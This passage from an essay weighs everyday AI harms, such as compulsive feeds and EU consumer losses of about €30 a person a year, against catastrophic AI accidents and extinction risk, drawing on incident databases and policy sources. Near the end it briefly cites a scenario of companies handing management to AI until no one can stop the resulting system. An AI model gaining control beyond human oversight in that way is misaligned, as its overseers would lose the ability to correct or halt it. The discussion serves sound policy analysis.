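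Failures account for nearly half of the incidents in the database, but their share of the total harm from AI may differ, because a single entry can cover one wrongful arrest or thousands of people. The database also depends on journalists, who are more likely to report a dramatic failure than a slow side effect, so Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents integration harm. The rule of treating borderline cases as unintentional also affects the totals.

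A more basic problem with recording engagement harms as incidents is that an incident has to be an event. Hoffmann's method also requires a direct link between what the AI did and the harm that followed. A lawsuit over one teenager's death could qualify, but twenty unwanted minutes a day for a hundred million people probably wouldn't, because that harm didn't happen on a particular day. Hoffmann says that many harms never appear as separate incidents, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

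Hoffmann recommends making incident reports mandatory, which would provide better information about failures but do little to reveal compulsive use. For that, regulators need the sort of evidence public health agencies collect, such as regular surveys and experiments with control groups.

### What does €30 a person amount to?

A money estimate can include harms that no incident report would capture. The European Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act puts the consumer losses it could prevent at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, as Domínguez de Olazábal reports. The European Union has about 450 million residents, so this comes to:

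€13,700,000,000 ÷ 450,000,000 ≈ €30 per person per year

That is about 8 cents a day, and only part of it comes from feeds. The proposal also covers misleading interfaces, subscriptions, personalised prices, paid influencers and virtual currencies in games, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The figure includes only losses the law could prevent, so the total harm could be much larger.

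The European Commission's earlier *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, from July 2025, estimated that consumers lose at least €7.9 billion a year, excluding lost time and harm to mental health. We can't calculate the value of the lost time by subtracting one figure from the other, because one is an estimate of losses and the other is an estimate of the losses the law would prevent.

Industry groups doubt the evidence behind the proposal. In a joint letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association for technology companies, they note that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board didn't find the evidence robust enough. But the board was reviewing a 2024 study of existing consumer law, so its criticism doesn't directly concern the €13.7 billion.

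The value of lost time is especially uncertain. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people gave up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to a tool that cut their use by about 24 minutes a day. They therefore paid about 50 cents for each of the 8.4 hours saved. Valuing the same hours at a wage of $15 would give a total thirty times as large. Fifty cents may be too little, since people may underestimate how much time a limit will save them, but $15 may be too much because an hour in a feed is rarely a complete loss.

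Comparing the €13.7 billion in consumer losses with deaths requires a monetary value for preventing a death. If a government is willing to spend €4 million on safety measures for each death they are expected to prevent, the losses are equivalent to about 3,400 deaths a year. At €2 million per death, they are equivalent to about 6,800.

Many people would reject this comparison whatever monetary value it placed on a life. Losing €30 a year is a nuisance, and it isn't clear that any number of nuisances is as bad as a death. Defenders of the comparison can answer that governments make such trade-offs whenever they decide how much to spend on making a road safer. The €30 is also an average, which may hide serious losses. If the entire loss fell on one person in fifty, each of them would lose about €1,500 a year, which is harder to dismiss.

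A catastrophe is even harder to compare with accidents, because the comparison depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. Suppose an AI disaster could kill everyone in the European Union. If its chance were 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected toll would be 45,000 deaths a year, about thirteen times the figure of 3,400. If the chance were 1 in a million, it would be 450, about an eighth of that figure. Car crashes happen often enough for us to calculate a rate, but we can't use past disasters to determine which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

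### Which should come first?

The best argument for giving everyday harms priority is that they are already happening and governments can test remedies for them. Hoffmann found that a system's potential for harm has so far been only weakly related to its capabilities. Many incidents involve simple, single-purpose software, and a feed's ranking model can keep someone awake without being able to hold a conversation. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models would miss such cases.

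But this evidence comes from past incidents, and the worst accidents may not resemble them. People who prioritise severe accidents stress that some losses are permanent. A company can quickly change a harmful feed and most users will recover, but society may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. Critch and Russell quote a 2023 statement by leading scientists and AI executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. One commenter on Krueger's post also favours focusing on extinction for a tactical reason, because arguments about lesser misconduct easily become political and make cooperation harder.

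The statement that Critch and Russell quote puts extinction alongside other large risks, such as pandemics, and doesn't say that governments should ignore everything else. Work on consumer harms and work on extinction risk also don't always compete for the same resources. A consumer regulator who stopped investigating autoplay wouldn't usually be qualified to test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities.

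Others argue that the choice is partly false because competition causes both problems. The DSA Observatory says that addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see similar pressure behind the Uber crash, and fear that countries will accept unsafe military AI if they think their adversaries are gaining an advantage from it. Krueger compares most of the catastrophic risk from AI to climate change, which also results from many people pursuing their own interests. Critch and Russell imagine companies handing their management to AI one after another to keep up with competitors, until nobody can stop the resulting system.

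Competition explains much, but not everything. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a well-meaning platform with no rivals still harms its users because it can't distinguish enjoyment from impulse. Problems with the same cause may also need different remedies. A law that made every video app pause after twenty videos would ease the competition between feeds, but AI companies would still be competing to build more capable models.

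Some methods of oversight could be useful for both these harms and accidents. Critch and Russell want companies with many users to keep accounts of how they affect people's wellbeing, and want regulators to examine interactive algorithms continually, as they do food and drugs. Regulators who learned to inspect a feed from the inside would gain experience in questioning engineers, reading experiments and noticing what a company had chosen not to measure. That experience would only partly prepare them for more dangerous systems. They can test a feed by giving different versions to different groups of users, but nobody can safely do that with a system whose failure might be catastrophic.
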